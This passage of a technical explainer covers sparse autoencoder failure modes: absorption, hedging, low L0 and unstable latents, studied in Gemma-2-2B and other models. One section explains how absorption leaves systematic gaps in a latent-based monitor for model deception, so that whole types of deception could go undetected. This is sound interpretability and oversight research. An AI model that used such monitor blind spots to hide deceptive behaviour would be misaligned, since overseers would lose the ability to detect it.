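The choice of k probably contributed to this result. On average, 2.14 of the features are present at once, but the autoencoder may use only two active latents. Full absorption reduces the average number of latents required to 1.90, just within the limit. The experiment therefore shows what happens when k is slightly too small, but not whether absorption would persist at k = 3.

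### The word "short" in Gemma-2-2B

For language models, Chanin and colleagues chose a task in which the parent feature is known for every input. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then asked it for the first letter of a new word. The activation vector at the new word's token should contain that letter. Spelling also provides many hierarchies, since every feature for a particular word implies a feature for its first letter.

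They applied Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind, to these vectors. In an autoencoder for layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looked like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", even though a linear probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", activated instead.

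The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But it activated about five times as strongly as latent 6510 on "short", so it added a similar amount of the S direction. In the toy model, full absorption gave a cosine similarity of 0.71. For latent 1085, the rest of the decoder direction is about eight times as long as the S component, presumably because a word has many other properties. A component this small would be easy to miss when comparing decoder directions.

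To test whether the component affects the model's output, the researchers ablated individual latents by setting their activations to zero. They measured the output as the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. They added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back in so that only the ablation could change the output. On "short", ablating latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while the effect of ablating any other latent was far below 0.5.

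This alone does not prove absorption, because the model might identify the word from latent 1085 and then work out its spelling in a later layer. To test this, the researchers removed the S component from the latent's decoder direction and ablated what was left. The effect almost disappeared, so the model had relied on the S component. For this word, the result adds causal evidence of absorption to the similarity between the directions.

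### The absorption rate

To measure how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate. For each letter, the procedure is as follows:

1. Find the main latents for the letter with the probes described above, so that ordinary splitting does not count as absorption.
2. Collect the tokens that a full linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
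3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on these tokens.
4. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of the letter's tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They judge that a splitting threshold from 0.01 to 0.05, a cosine threshold from 0 to 0.05 and an ablation lead from 0.5 to 3.0 would work about as well. The cosine threshold excludes little, since about one random direction in nine would exceed 0.025 in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space. Typical absorbing latents have cosines between 0.05 and 0.15.

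The procedure therefore relies mostly on the ablation test. It omits the second ablation that made the case of "short" so convincing, and some of the counted latents could matter for reasons other than the letter's direction.

The reasons to expect an undercount are stronger. The metric misses every case in which two or more latents share the parent's direction, because no single latent then has a clear lead. It also misses partial absorption, because it requires the main latents to be completely inactive.

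The metric stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Around layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word's token to the final token, where it will produce the answer. In later layers, ablating a latent at the word's token has almost no effect, even if the latent has absorbed the letter. Chanin and colleagues expect absorption to continue in these layers but cannot confirm it with this metric.

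A proposed variant of the absorption test replaces ablation with a calculation. It divides a latent's contribution along the probe direction by the activation vector's component in that direction, and requires the ratio to exceed a threshold. It is faster, works in every layer and can be extended to several absorbing latents or to weakly active parents. However, it measures what a latent adds to the reconstruction, not what the model uses.

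### Width and sparsity

In the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, the absorption rate was higher in wider autoencoders and in sparser ones, but it followed no clear pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in autoencoders, including TopK ones, that they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They concluded that changing the size or sparsity would not be enough to remove it.

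Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, later compared absorption across a wider range of sparsity in 36 autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, on about 169,000 tokens. They used the variant of the absorption metric without ablation and required the absorbing latent to supply at least 40% of the letter's component. The TopK autoencoders with 65,000 latents had absorption rates of 22–32% at an L0 of 20 to 40. At an L0 of 160 or more, no TopK autoencoder exceeded 2.4%.

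The absorption rate never exceeded 7.8% in ReLU autoencoders, but in the sparsest of them it was low because they had no proper latent for the letter that could be absorbed. Their main latents were active on only 9–70% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent carried the letter's direction on the rest.

Nor is a high L0 a free remedy. The following figures are for TopK autoencoders with 65,000 latents, where a child latent is any other latent with at least half of its tokens in the letter:

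| L0 | Letter's tokens on which a child latent is active but no main latent is | How often the parent is active when a child latent is | Precision of the first main latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35% | 41% | 80% |
| 160 | 4% | 91% | 42% |
| 640 | 0% | 99% | 16% |

The gaps close because the main latent becomes active on almost everything. At an L0 of 640, it was active on at least half of the tokens of about nine letters. Chanin and colleagues saw the same trade-off between recall and precision in Gemma Scope. F1 scores there were highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, but the best L0 varied by letter, and no autoencoder matched the linear probe.

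These results cover autoencoders with up to about 65,000 latents and do not show whether the rate keeps rising in much larger ones.

### Many absorbing latents, and not always children

The toy model has one child for each parent, but thousands of words can start with the same letter. In a TopK autoencoder with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, Zhang and colleagues found about 79 absorbing latents per letter. Each accounted for only about 1% of the tokens that the main latents missed. Most responded to a word or word stem, often together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem".

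Some absorbing latents were not strictly children, because they also activated on tokens without the parent feature. In a smaller autoencoder, the main latent for S missed 682 test tokens, and other latents absorbed 486 of these. A single latent for the letter sequence "st" absorbed 306 of the 486. It also activated on tokens such as "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens started with S. Across the autoencoders, typically about half of an absorbing latent's tokens did not start with the relevant letter.

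Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. They report that none of 7,067 absorbing latents was active mainly on tokens where the corresponding main latent was also active. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a latent counts as absorbing when it is active where the main latents are inactive, so the result partly follows from the definition. The share of tokens that don't start with the letter doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that absorption extends well beyond strict hierarchies, to pairs that co-occur much less often than the 95% in the toy experiment.

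The parent latent also becomes inactive in a different way in the TopK autoencoders than in the toy model, where its encoder subtracts the child's direction until the pre-activation reaches zero. In the TopK autoencoders with k = 20, the main latent's pre-activation was still positive on 85–96% of the tokens where only a child latent was active, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. The main latent was inactive because other latents had higher pre-activations. It was usually not close to the cut-off, with a median rank between 500 and 2,900 at k = 80 and above.

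Zhang and colleagues also found that the encoder directions of main and child latents were nearly perpendicular, whereas the toy model gives a cosine similarity of −0.71. The same mechanism is still possible, because a parent's encoder that subtracts 79 mutually perpendicular child directions equally has a cosine similarity of only −0.11 with each child.

### What gaps mean for monitoring a model

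Someone who wants to detect deception by a language model might find a latent that is active on many deceptive texts. Researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. This can show that the latent seldom gives false alarms, but not how much deception it misses. Researchers could find the gaps in the first-letter experiments only because every token had a known label, and no complete set of labels exists for deception.

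Absorption makes these gaps systematic rather than random. Latent 6510 fails to activate on "short" because another latent activates for that word instead, so checking more examples of the same kind would not help. A deception latent could likewise miss a whole type of deception that has its own latent. At an absorption rate of 22–32%, a monitor based on the main latents would miss that share of the cases a linear probe detects, plus any missed through other errors.

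Absorption may also make it harder to edit a model's behavior. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that Gemma-2-2B named by switching off the main latent for the true letter and switching on the one for another letter. With the best autoencoders, in layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but the effect ranged from complete for some tokens to none for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since switching off a latent that is already inactive does nothing, but the experiment did not establish that it was the cause.

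The reconstruction still contains the information about the parent. In the family of solutions from the proof, its component along a_p is (1 − δ) + δ = 1 for every δ, and the parent latent's decoder direction remains a_p. A monitor could therefore use the dot product of the activation vector with that decoder direction instead of the latent's activation, in effect using the autoencoder to find a linear probe. In a real model, this dot product would include interference from other features that overlap with the parent.

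A latent can miss tokens for reasons other than absorption. Zhang and colleagues took the most specific latent that covered most of a letter's tokens and examined the tokens it missed. Only 19% of these were absorbed. The others included many Indonesian verbs, whose first letter the model represents only weakly. Across autoencoders, the share of missed tokens had almost no correlation with the absorption rate (0.15). Low recall shows that a latent is an unreliable detector, but the reason has to be established separately.

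There is also much less evidence of absorption for features of meaning than for features of spelling. Zhang and colleagues compared word lists, such as weekdays and months, with broader groups such as "time". The latent that best covered the list was not nested within the group's latent in 60% of cases, compared with 13% for random subsets of the group. Absorption could explain this, but they did not test whether the list's latent carried the group's direction.

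### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption requires the parent latent to have different encoder and decoder vectors, because it must respond to a_p − a_c but add a_p to the reconstruction. An obvious remedy is to tie the weights, so that each latent encodes and decodes with the same vector. In the four-feature experiment, an autoencoder with tied weights learned all the features correctly despite the hierarchy.

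The parent latent's vector must be a_p to reconstruct inputs that contain only the parent feature. Its dot product with the activation vector is then 1 whether or not the child is present, because the child's direction is perpendicular to a_p. No bias can therefore turn the latent off in only one of these cases.

Tied weights also recovered the correct features when ten features shared nine dimensions and had cosine similarities of about ±0.1, but the reconstruction was no longer exact. When feature directions overlap, an accurate encoder has to use different directions from the decoder, as in the earlier worked example, and tying the weights prevents this.

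A tied autoencoder can avoid such errors only by learning perpendicular vectors. When a parent and child have overlapping directions, this favours storing the child-specific part instead of the child's whole vector, which would be desirable. But reconstruction becomes less accurate for unrelated features that overlap because the model has more features than dimensions.

The more serious limit is that the autoencoders in these successful tests had at least as many latents as there were features. With fewer latents than features, tied autoencoders mixed parent and child features even when all the features were at right angles to each other. Autoencoders for language models probably have fewer latents than there are features, and tied autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B still contained latents that appeared to mix features.

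## Hedging of child features into their parent

An autoencoder with too few latents mixes child features into parent latents, the reverse of what happens in absorption. Suppose it has room for an "animal" latent but not a "dog" latent. Ideally, the animal latent would represent only "animal", and the reconstruction would leave out whatever distinguishes a dog. But adding a little of "dog" to the animal latent lowers the reconstruction error, so training favours it. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this effect hedging in *Feature Hedging*.

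### One latent for two features

Let the parent's direction a_p and the child's direction a_c have length 1 and be at right angles. As in the first example of absorption, 20% of inputs contain only the parent (x = a_p), 5% contain both (x = a_p + a_c), and the rest are zero. The autoencoder has one linear latent without a bias, and its encoder and decoder share a direction d of length 1. The reconstruction is then (d·x)d, and the squared error is

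‖x‖² − (d·x)².

The first term doesn't depend on d, so the best direction maximizes the average of (d·x)². This average equals dᵀMd, where M is the second-moment matrix. Its diagonal entries are the average squared strengths of the two features, and its off-diagonal entries are the average product of their strengths. Here M has the rows (0.25, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05).

The best d is M's leading eigenvector, the direction that M stretches most without turning it. Here it is a_p + 0.24a_c, scaled to length 1. The "parent" latent therefore has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the parent and 0.23 with the child.

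| Direction of the latent | Error, parent alone | Error, parent and child | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| a_p | 0 | 1 | 0.050 |
| a_p + 0.24a_c, scaled | 0.053 | 0.553 | 0.038 |

If the latent tilts towards the child by a small angle θ, the error rises by about θ² on inputs with the parent alone and falls by about 2θ on inputs with both. For small enough θ, the fall outweighs the rise, so some tilt reduces the average error however rare the child is. The best direction tilts further towards the child when the child is more frequent. If 10% of inputs contain only the parent and 30% contain both, the best direction is a_p + 0.85a_c.

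A hedged latent can still detect the parent feature well. In the example, its activation is 0.97 for the parent alone and 1.20 for the parent and child together, so it has none of the gaps that absorption produces. It works less well for editing, because adding its direction to a text about a cat would also add some "dog".

When a parent has several children, the latent's direction includes part of each child's direction. If every animal text is about exactly one of K equally common kinds, the best direction is a_p plus 1/K of each child's direction. This is the average of the full vectors for the K kinds, which is also a common definition of the "animal" vector. In this case, whether the latent is mixed depends on whether the parent is defined as a_p or as this average.

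Peng and colleagues give a real example from an autoencoder with 512 latents, trained on a text embedding model. They expressed one of its latents as a combination of directions from their largest autoencoder, which they used as stand-ins for the true features. The latent was 0.91 times the direction for the prefix "a", plus 0.11 times "as", 0.08 times "ab" and smaller amounts of "ap" and "ah". It was active on 88–100% of the test inputs for each of the four longer prefixes.

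### Hedging compared with absorption

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Pressure for sparsity |
| Latents available | One for the parent, none for the child | One for each |
| Parent latent's encoder | Gains some of the child's direction | Subtracts some of the child's direction |
| Parent latent's decoder | Gains some of the child's direction | Stays the same |
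| Child latent's decoder | No such latent | Gains the parent's direction |
| In a wider autoencoder | Weaker | Stronger |
| Relation between the features | Any correlation | Hierarchy, or something close to it |

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent hedging between a parent and child. The child never occurs alone, so including it in the parent latent doesn't make that latent active on any additional inputs. Chanin and colleagues found that an L1 coefficient of 0.1 left the best direction practically unchanged.

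A researcher also cannot avoid both hedging and absorption by changing the width. A second latent in the example above would end the hedging, but the sparsity penalty would then favour absorption.

### Correlated and anticorrelated features

Chanin and colleagues also trained single-latent autoencoders on two features, A and B, that were not in a hierarchy. These autoencoders had a decoder bias, a fixed vector added to every reconstruction, which changes the result. Suppose the latent has activation 1 when A is present and 0 otherwise. The squared error is lowest when the reconstruction of inputs with A contains the average amount of B found in those inputs, and likewise for inputs without A. When A is absent, only the bias can supply B, so the bias contains B in proportion to how often B occurs without A. When A is present, the latent has to add the difference between B's frequency with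 A and its frequency without A.

| Relation of B to A | B's frequency with A | B's frequency without A | B in the bias | B in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 20% | 0% | 0 | +0.2 |
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Anticorrelated | 10% | 20% | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The trained autoencoders followed this pattern. When B was a child, its share of the latent was about a quarter of A's, slightly more than in the table because the encoder also responded to B. When the features were independent, the latent matched A alone and the bias contained B with strength 0.2. When they were anticorrelated, the latent contained a negative amount of B.

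A linear latent without a bias cannot produce this negative mixing, because the off-diagonal entry of M is the frequency with which the features occur together, which is never negative. For the anticorrelated pair in the table, the best direction without a bias would contain +0.30 of B. A latent without a bias therefore mixes any features that occur together, while a latent with a bias mixes features that occur together more or less often than chance.

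A strong L1 penalty removed the mixing for the positively correlated pair, because a latent containing B also activates when B occurs alone. The penalty did not help with the anticorrelated pair, because subtracting B never makes the latent more active. With two latents, the autoencoder learned both features correctly for both pairs, even with a weak penalty. So for features that are only correlated, enough width can eliminate the mixing.

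### Hedging in language models

There is no known list of a real model's features to check against, so Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging by widening autoencoders. They trained each one on Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.2-1B activations from 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained it on another 250 million. They also gave a copy without the new latents the same extra training. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the parts that the new latents now represent, so the old decoder directions in the two versions should differ along the directions of the new latents. The test uses the decoder because absorption by a new child latent would change only the parent's encoder.

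The hedging degree is the average size of this difference along the new latents' directions, minus its size along 64 random directions. It was above zero in every autoencoder, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much higher in those with 4,096 or fewer. L0 and the choice of layer had less effect. BatchTopK autoencoders had higher values than L1 autoencoders, perhaps because the L1 penalty discourages mixing between positively correlated features.

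The theory predicts the decline with width. That no value reached zero is weaker evidence, because some overlap above the random level would be likely even without hedging. Training tends to move decoder directions within the part of the space where activations vary most, and new latents point there too.

One case study added a single latent to an autoencoder with 8,192. The new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in these links and in links to other kinds of files. This looks like a parent latent losing part of its child feature, though it is only one example.

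### Balancing the two errors in nested autoencoders

Nested (or Matryoshka) autoencoders counter absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the input on their own, then requiring the same of successively larger groups that include them. A parent latent in the first group cannot leave gaps for a child latent to fill, because the first group doesn't contain the child latent. But this makes the first group a very narrow autoencoder, and hedging is strongest in very narrow autoencoders.

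The two effects change the parent's encoder in opposite ways, so Chanin and colleagues proposed balancing them by weighting the loss of each inner group by an adjustable coefficient β. They tested this on a parent present in 25% of inputs, with three children that each occurred in 15% of those. The autoencoder had four latents, and its inner group contained only the parent latent. At β = 0, which is equivalent to an ordinary autoencoder, the parent latent's encoder subtracted the children's directions. When only the inner loss trained the parent latent, its encoder added them. At β = 0.25 the effects nearly cancelled and every latent was almost correct. Training started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that this solution is nearly stable but doesn't show that training would find it.

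A single weight β cannot suit every child. When the three children occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best β was about 0.17. Even at that value, the parent latent contained some of the most common child, and the rarest child was slightly absorbed.

The experiments on Gemma-2-2B used nested groups of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, and set each group's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger group's. A multiple of 0 gives an ordinary autoencoder, and 1 gives a standard nested one. A multiple of about 0.75 beat both on three measures: sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing one concept's latents leaves other concepts intact. A fourth measure, spurious concept removal, favoured higher multiples, although it should capture much the same property as targeted probe perturbation. Chanin later found, in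 *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, that targeted probe perturbation and spurious concept removal are both too unreliable to use, so only sparse probing and feature splitting still support a multiple of about 0.75.

Standard nested autoencoders can be the better choice despite hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained several types of autoencoder with 4,096 latents on the 16,384 artificial features of *SynthSAEBench*, so all were too narrow to give each feature its own latent. The nested type detected features best of these, with an F1 score of up to about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear probes, although its reconstructions were poor. Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction but slightly lowered F1, as expected from hedging.

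### Too few active latents

An autoencoder can have enough latents but be unable to activate enough of them at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that latents also mix correlated features when L0, the number of latents active per input, is below the true number of active features.

The smallest test had five features at right angles, each present in 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK autoencoder with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all the features. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each contained a component of the first feature, even though training started from the correct solution. This component was negative when the correlation was −0.4 and absent when there was no correlation.

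In a larger test with 50 features, 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary under the same limit had an error of 4.88. *Sparse but Wrong* concludes that comparing autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given L0, as researchers often do, would favour a mixed dictionary over the correct one.

An L0 of 18 also produced mixed latents but left many others correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every latent. When more latents are active than needed, many dictionaries reconstruct the input equally well, and nothing favours the correct one.

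Whether L0 starts too high or too low also matters during training. The autoencoder recovered the correct features when L0 started at 20 and fell to 11, but many latents stayed wrong when it started at 2 and rose to 11. The post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes another remedy, which adds a loss computed with a low L0 to one computed with a high L0. In a test with 20 features, of which about five were active, the autoencoder recovered all 20 when the high-L0 loss had enough weight.

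### What a low L0 does to a parent and child

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the mixing of features caused by a low L0 as a form of hedging, because reconstruction error drives it. For a strict parent and child, however, it can produce absorption. In an example from their proof, 40% of inputs contain only the first feature, 40% contain both, and only one of two latents may be active. The second latent is fixed at the second feature's direction. A first latent that matches the first feature then gives an error of 0.4, while one that mixes 0.6 of the first feature with 0.4 of the second gives 0.154.

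But the second feature never occurs alone in this example, so it is a child of the first, and a better dictionary exists. With full absorption, one latent has the direction a_p and the other has the direction a_p + a_c (scaled to length 1), so a single active latent reconstructs each input exactly. The five-feature test is consistent with this, since the feature shared by many inputs entered the latents of the other features.

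A second theorem extends the argument to any number of features. If two features are sometimes present together when the limit allows only one of their latents to be active, tilting one latent slightly towards the other feature lowers the error. *Sparse but Wrong* states that the tilt is negative for anticorrelated features, but this does not follow from the proof. The derivative depends on the product of the two features' strengths, which is positive whenever both are present. The theorem therefore predicts positive mixing even for uncorrelated and anticorrelated pairs, which does not match the experiments. This is probably because the theorem assumes an autoencoder without a bias, while the trained autoencoders had a bias that could account for average co-occurrence.

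In practice, training may not reach the mixed solution. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) trained 200 small autoencoders on artificial nested features, across ten combinations of nesting, penalty and width. None recovered the full dictionary, and none merged features. They reconstructed the inputs almost perfectly, but most latents were far from any true feature, and about ten times too many were active. This resembles the mixing at high L0, so the result doesn't test the claim about low L0.

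### Choosing L0 from the decoder

If many latents contain part of the same feature, their decoder directions become more similar. Two latents that each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a shared feature, and are otherwise perpendicular, have a cosine similarity of 0.09 with each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose training autoencoders at several values of L0 and comparing the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. In the test with 50 features, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

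The best L0 also depends on width. With 25 latents for the same 50 features, the average was lowest near 7.6, the number of active features among the 25 most common. The latents were also cleanest there, but they still contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own. A well-chosen L0 therefore doesn't remove hedging caused by having too few latents.

They trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probes that combined a few latents worked best near that same L0. Most public autoencoders they surveyed had an L0 below 100. Peng and colleagues likewise suspect that Anthropic's large autoencoders allow too few active latents, because many related latents in those autoencoders have similar directions. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, k mattered but did not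 have to be exact.

*Sparse but Wrong* warns that the minimum is sometimes broad, so the measure is better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the best one. There may also be no single best value. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed.

The measure is of little use for judging any particular parent and child. With 32,768 latents, it averages over more than 500 million pairs, so a few thousand badly mixed families would hardly change it. Its justification also depends on the true directions being at right angles. If a model represents "dog" by a vector that includes "animal", even the correct dictionary of whole vectors would have a higher average similarity.

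In the first-letter experiments, the main latents had already lost much of their precision at an L0 of 160, which also weakens the case for an L0 near 200. A probe that combines 16 latents, as in one of the tests in *Sparse but Wrong*, can tolerate this imprecision, but someone who wants one clean latent for the parent may need a lower L0.

A mixed latent may accurately describe the model. Shi and colleagues point out that networks with too few dimensions themselves merge correlated features. If a language model has only one direction for two features, an autoencoder that learns this direction represents the model correctly, even if people would list the features separately.

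## Whether larger autoencoders recover both parent and child

Hedging weakens as an autoencoder gets wider, but absorption gets worse, so a very large autoencoder may not learn separate latents for a parent and its child. Researchers disagree about this partly because they disagree about what latents are. Some think latents are useful pieces that depend on dictionary size and random seed, and that no size yields the right ones. Others think language models build their activations from a fixed set of basic features, and that a large enough autoencoder with suitable sparsity will find both parents and children.

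### Latents that come apart

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents form a complete set of indivisible units. They used autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on a middle layer of GPT-2 small, an early open language model.

One experiment tested whether a smaller autoencoder was complete by copying latents into it from a larger one. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller autoencoder tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. More similar latents tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the combined autoencoder represented the same thing twice. Some of these resembled several of the smaller autoencoder's latents, which suggests that they were combinations of those latents.

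To test whether latents are indivisible, they trained a meta-autoencoder on the decoder directions of another autoencoder. It rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions from about four of its own 2,304 latents. It split the direction of an "Einstein" latent into pieces for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's pieces, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. The pieces also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder about the same size as the meta-autoencoder.

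Leask and colleagues argue that the pressure for sparsity leads larger autoencoders to combine features in a single latent. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, but two must be active each time. With nine latents, an autoencoder can give each combination its own latent, such as "blue square", and only one needs to be active per input. An "Einstein" latent that contains "scientist" also reduces the number of active latents, so the "blue square" latent is a case of absorption with more than one parent.

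The meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of their content was not explained by shared components. A latent that can be decomposed this way may also be faithful to the language model, if the model's own vector for "dog" contains its vector for "animal". L0 stayed between 35 and 44 while the number of latents grew 128-fold, so these autoencoders show the effect of adding latents without increasing how many are active at once.

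### Latents that change with the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same latent in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and the share was 30% with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared latents had clear interpretations.

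The overlap between seeds rose with longer training but fell with more latents and a higher k. Since absorption becomes rarer as k rises, Paulo and Belrose infer that absorption is not the main reason autoencoders differ between seeds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. When the researchers replaced GPT-2 with a copy that had random weights, most of the stability disappeared, so the stability reflects something the language model has learned.

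The unstable latents differed individually between runs, but together they spanned much the same subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 feature directions lay in one plane. Almost every run recovered the other 80 directions, while the latents for those 20 usually differed between runs. A parent and child may behave similarly on a smaller scale, since the data don't determine the child's direction within their shared plane.

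### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that a fixed set of "atomic" features exists, and derive what autoencoders of different sizes should then learn. They assume a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation vector is exactly a sum of M unit-length directions, each multiplied by a strength. At most K of the strengths are positive, and the rest are zero. The directions must also satisfy the lower bound of the restricted isometry property for groups of 2K directions, so that each activation vector determines its strengths uniquely.

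The uniqueness theorem compares the atomic dictionary with any dictionary that satisfies the same condition and reproduces every activation vector exactly. Such a dictionary cannot use fewer than K directions per input. If it has fewer than M directions in total, it must use at least 2K of them on some inputs. If it has M directions in total and uses K per input, as the atomic dictionary does, then the two dictionaries are the same.

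The theorem assumes that the strengths of features vary freely and that features occur in every combination. The example of colours and shapes, where nine combined latents represent each input with one active latent instead of two, doesn't contradict it, because those latents are exact only if colour and shape always have the same relative strength. The theorem leaves open what happens in dictionaries with more than M directions that use K or more per input.

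The recovery principle covers autoencoders that have fewer latents than there are features and reconstruct imperfectly. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain feature i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. If an autoencoder has m latents, at most K of them active, and a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the lowest possible, it recovers every feature for which

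pᵢ ≥ C·T(m).

C is a constant that does not depend on m. An autoencoder "recovers" a feature if some latent has nearly the same direction as the feature in its decoder and is active on nearly the same inputs. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the autoencoder recovers more common features first. The proof requires that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the r-th most common feature is proportional to 1/r², the condition covers only about √m features even when C is 1, or about 360 for an autoencoder with 131,072 latents. The actual C is larger, so the condition covers fewer. The theorem also assumes that k, the autoencoder's limit on active latents, exactly equals K, and nobody knows K for a real model. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the features, and recovery still worked when k was somewhat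 wrong.

A parent and child violate the requirement that each feature sometimes occurs without the other. The hierarchical version therefore assumes families of one parent and two children, where the parent always occurs with exactly one child. Because each family takes three latents, the condition becomes p ≥ C·T(m/3), where p is the share of inputs that contain the parent and T is now a sum over families. The theorem guarantees one latent that is active whenever the parent is present and one for each child, but does not determine the children's exact directions.

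### One, two or three latents for a family

Peng and colleagues illustrate the prediction with texts that are about either a cat or a dog. Let the directions for "pet", "cat" and "dog" be at right angles. A text about a cat has the vector a_pet + a_cat, and a text about a dog has a_pet + a_dog. The best dictionary depends on how many latents the autoencoder can spend on this family:

| Latents | Decoder directions, before scaling to length 1 | Active per text | Error, all strengths 1 | Error, varying strengths |
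|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2a_pet + a_cat + a_dog | 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 2 | a_pet + a_cat; a_pet + a_dog | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 3 | a_pet; a_cat; a_dog | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses the same directions but draws the strengths of parent and child independently and evenly between 0 and 1.

With one latent, the autoencoder hedges, but the latent is still active on all pets. With two latents, each child's latent absorbs the parent, and no latent is active on all pets. With three, the parent has its own latent again. The theory therefore predicts that a parent latent can disappear as an autoencoder grows and return when it grows further.

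The third latent improves the reconstruction only if the strengths of parent and child vary separately, because a mixture contains them in a fixed proportion. If all strengths are 1, the third latent doubles the number of active latents without improving the reconstruction. The autoencoder must also be able to use two latents per text. If k is 1, a latent that is active on every text about a pet prevents "cat" or "dog" from being active too, however large the dictionary is.

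### Which latents persist

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two embedding models that turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors from each model, and raised k from 32 in the smallest autoencoder to 128 in the largest.

If autoencoders recover the most common features first, many latents of a small autoencoder should reappear in every larger one. In the autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 73% (Gemini) and 69% (Nemotron) of the decoder directions had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger autoencoders. The shares were 60% and 66% when matches were judged by the inputs on which the latents were active. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal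 components, the directions of greatest variance.

These results are consistent with the findings on random seeds. Two Gemini autoencoders with different seeds shared 87% of their directions at 4,096 latents but only 54% at 32,768, not far from the 42% on Pythia-160M. According to the theory, the share falls because a larger autoencoder only partly recovers many rare features. As this predicts, common latents in the larger autoencoders were much more likely to appear with both seeds.

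Persistence is weaker evidence about parents and children, because the cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 is too low to distinguish a child latent that has absorbed its parent from one that hasn't. If the parent and child directions are at right angles, the cosine similarity between a_c and a_c + a_p is 0.71. A "dog" latent that contains all of "pet" in a small autoencoder would count as the same latent as a "dog" latent without "pet" in a larger one.

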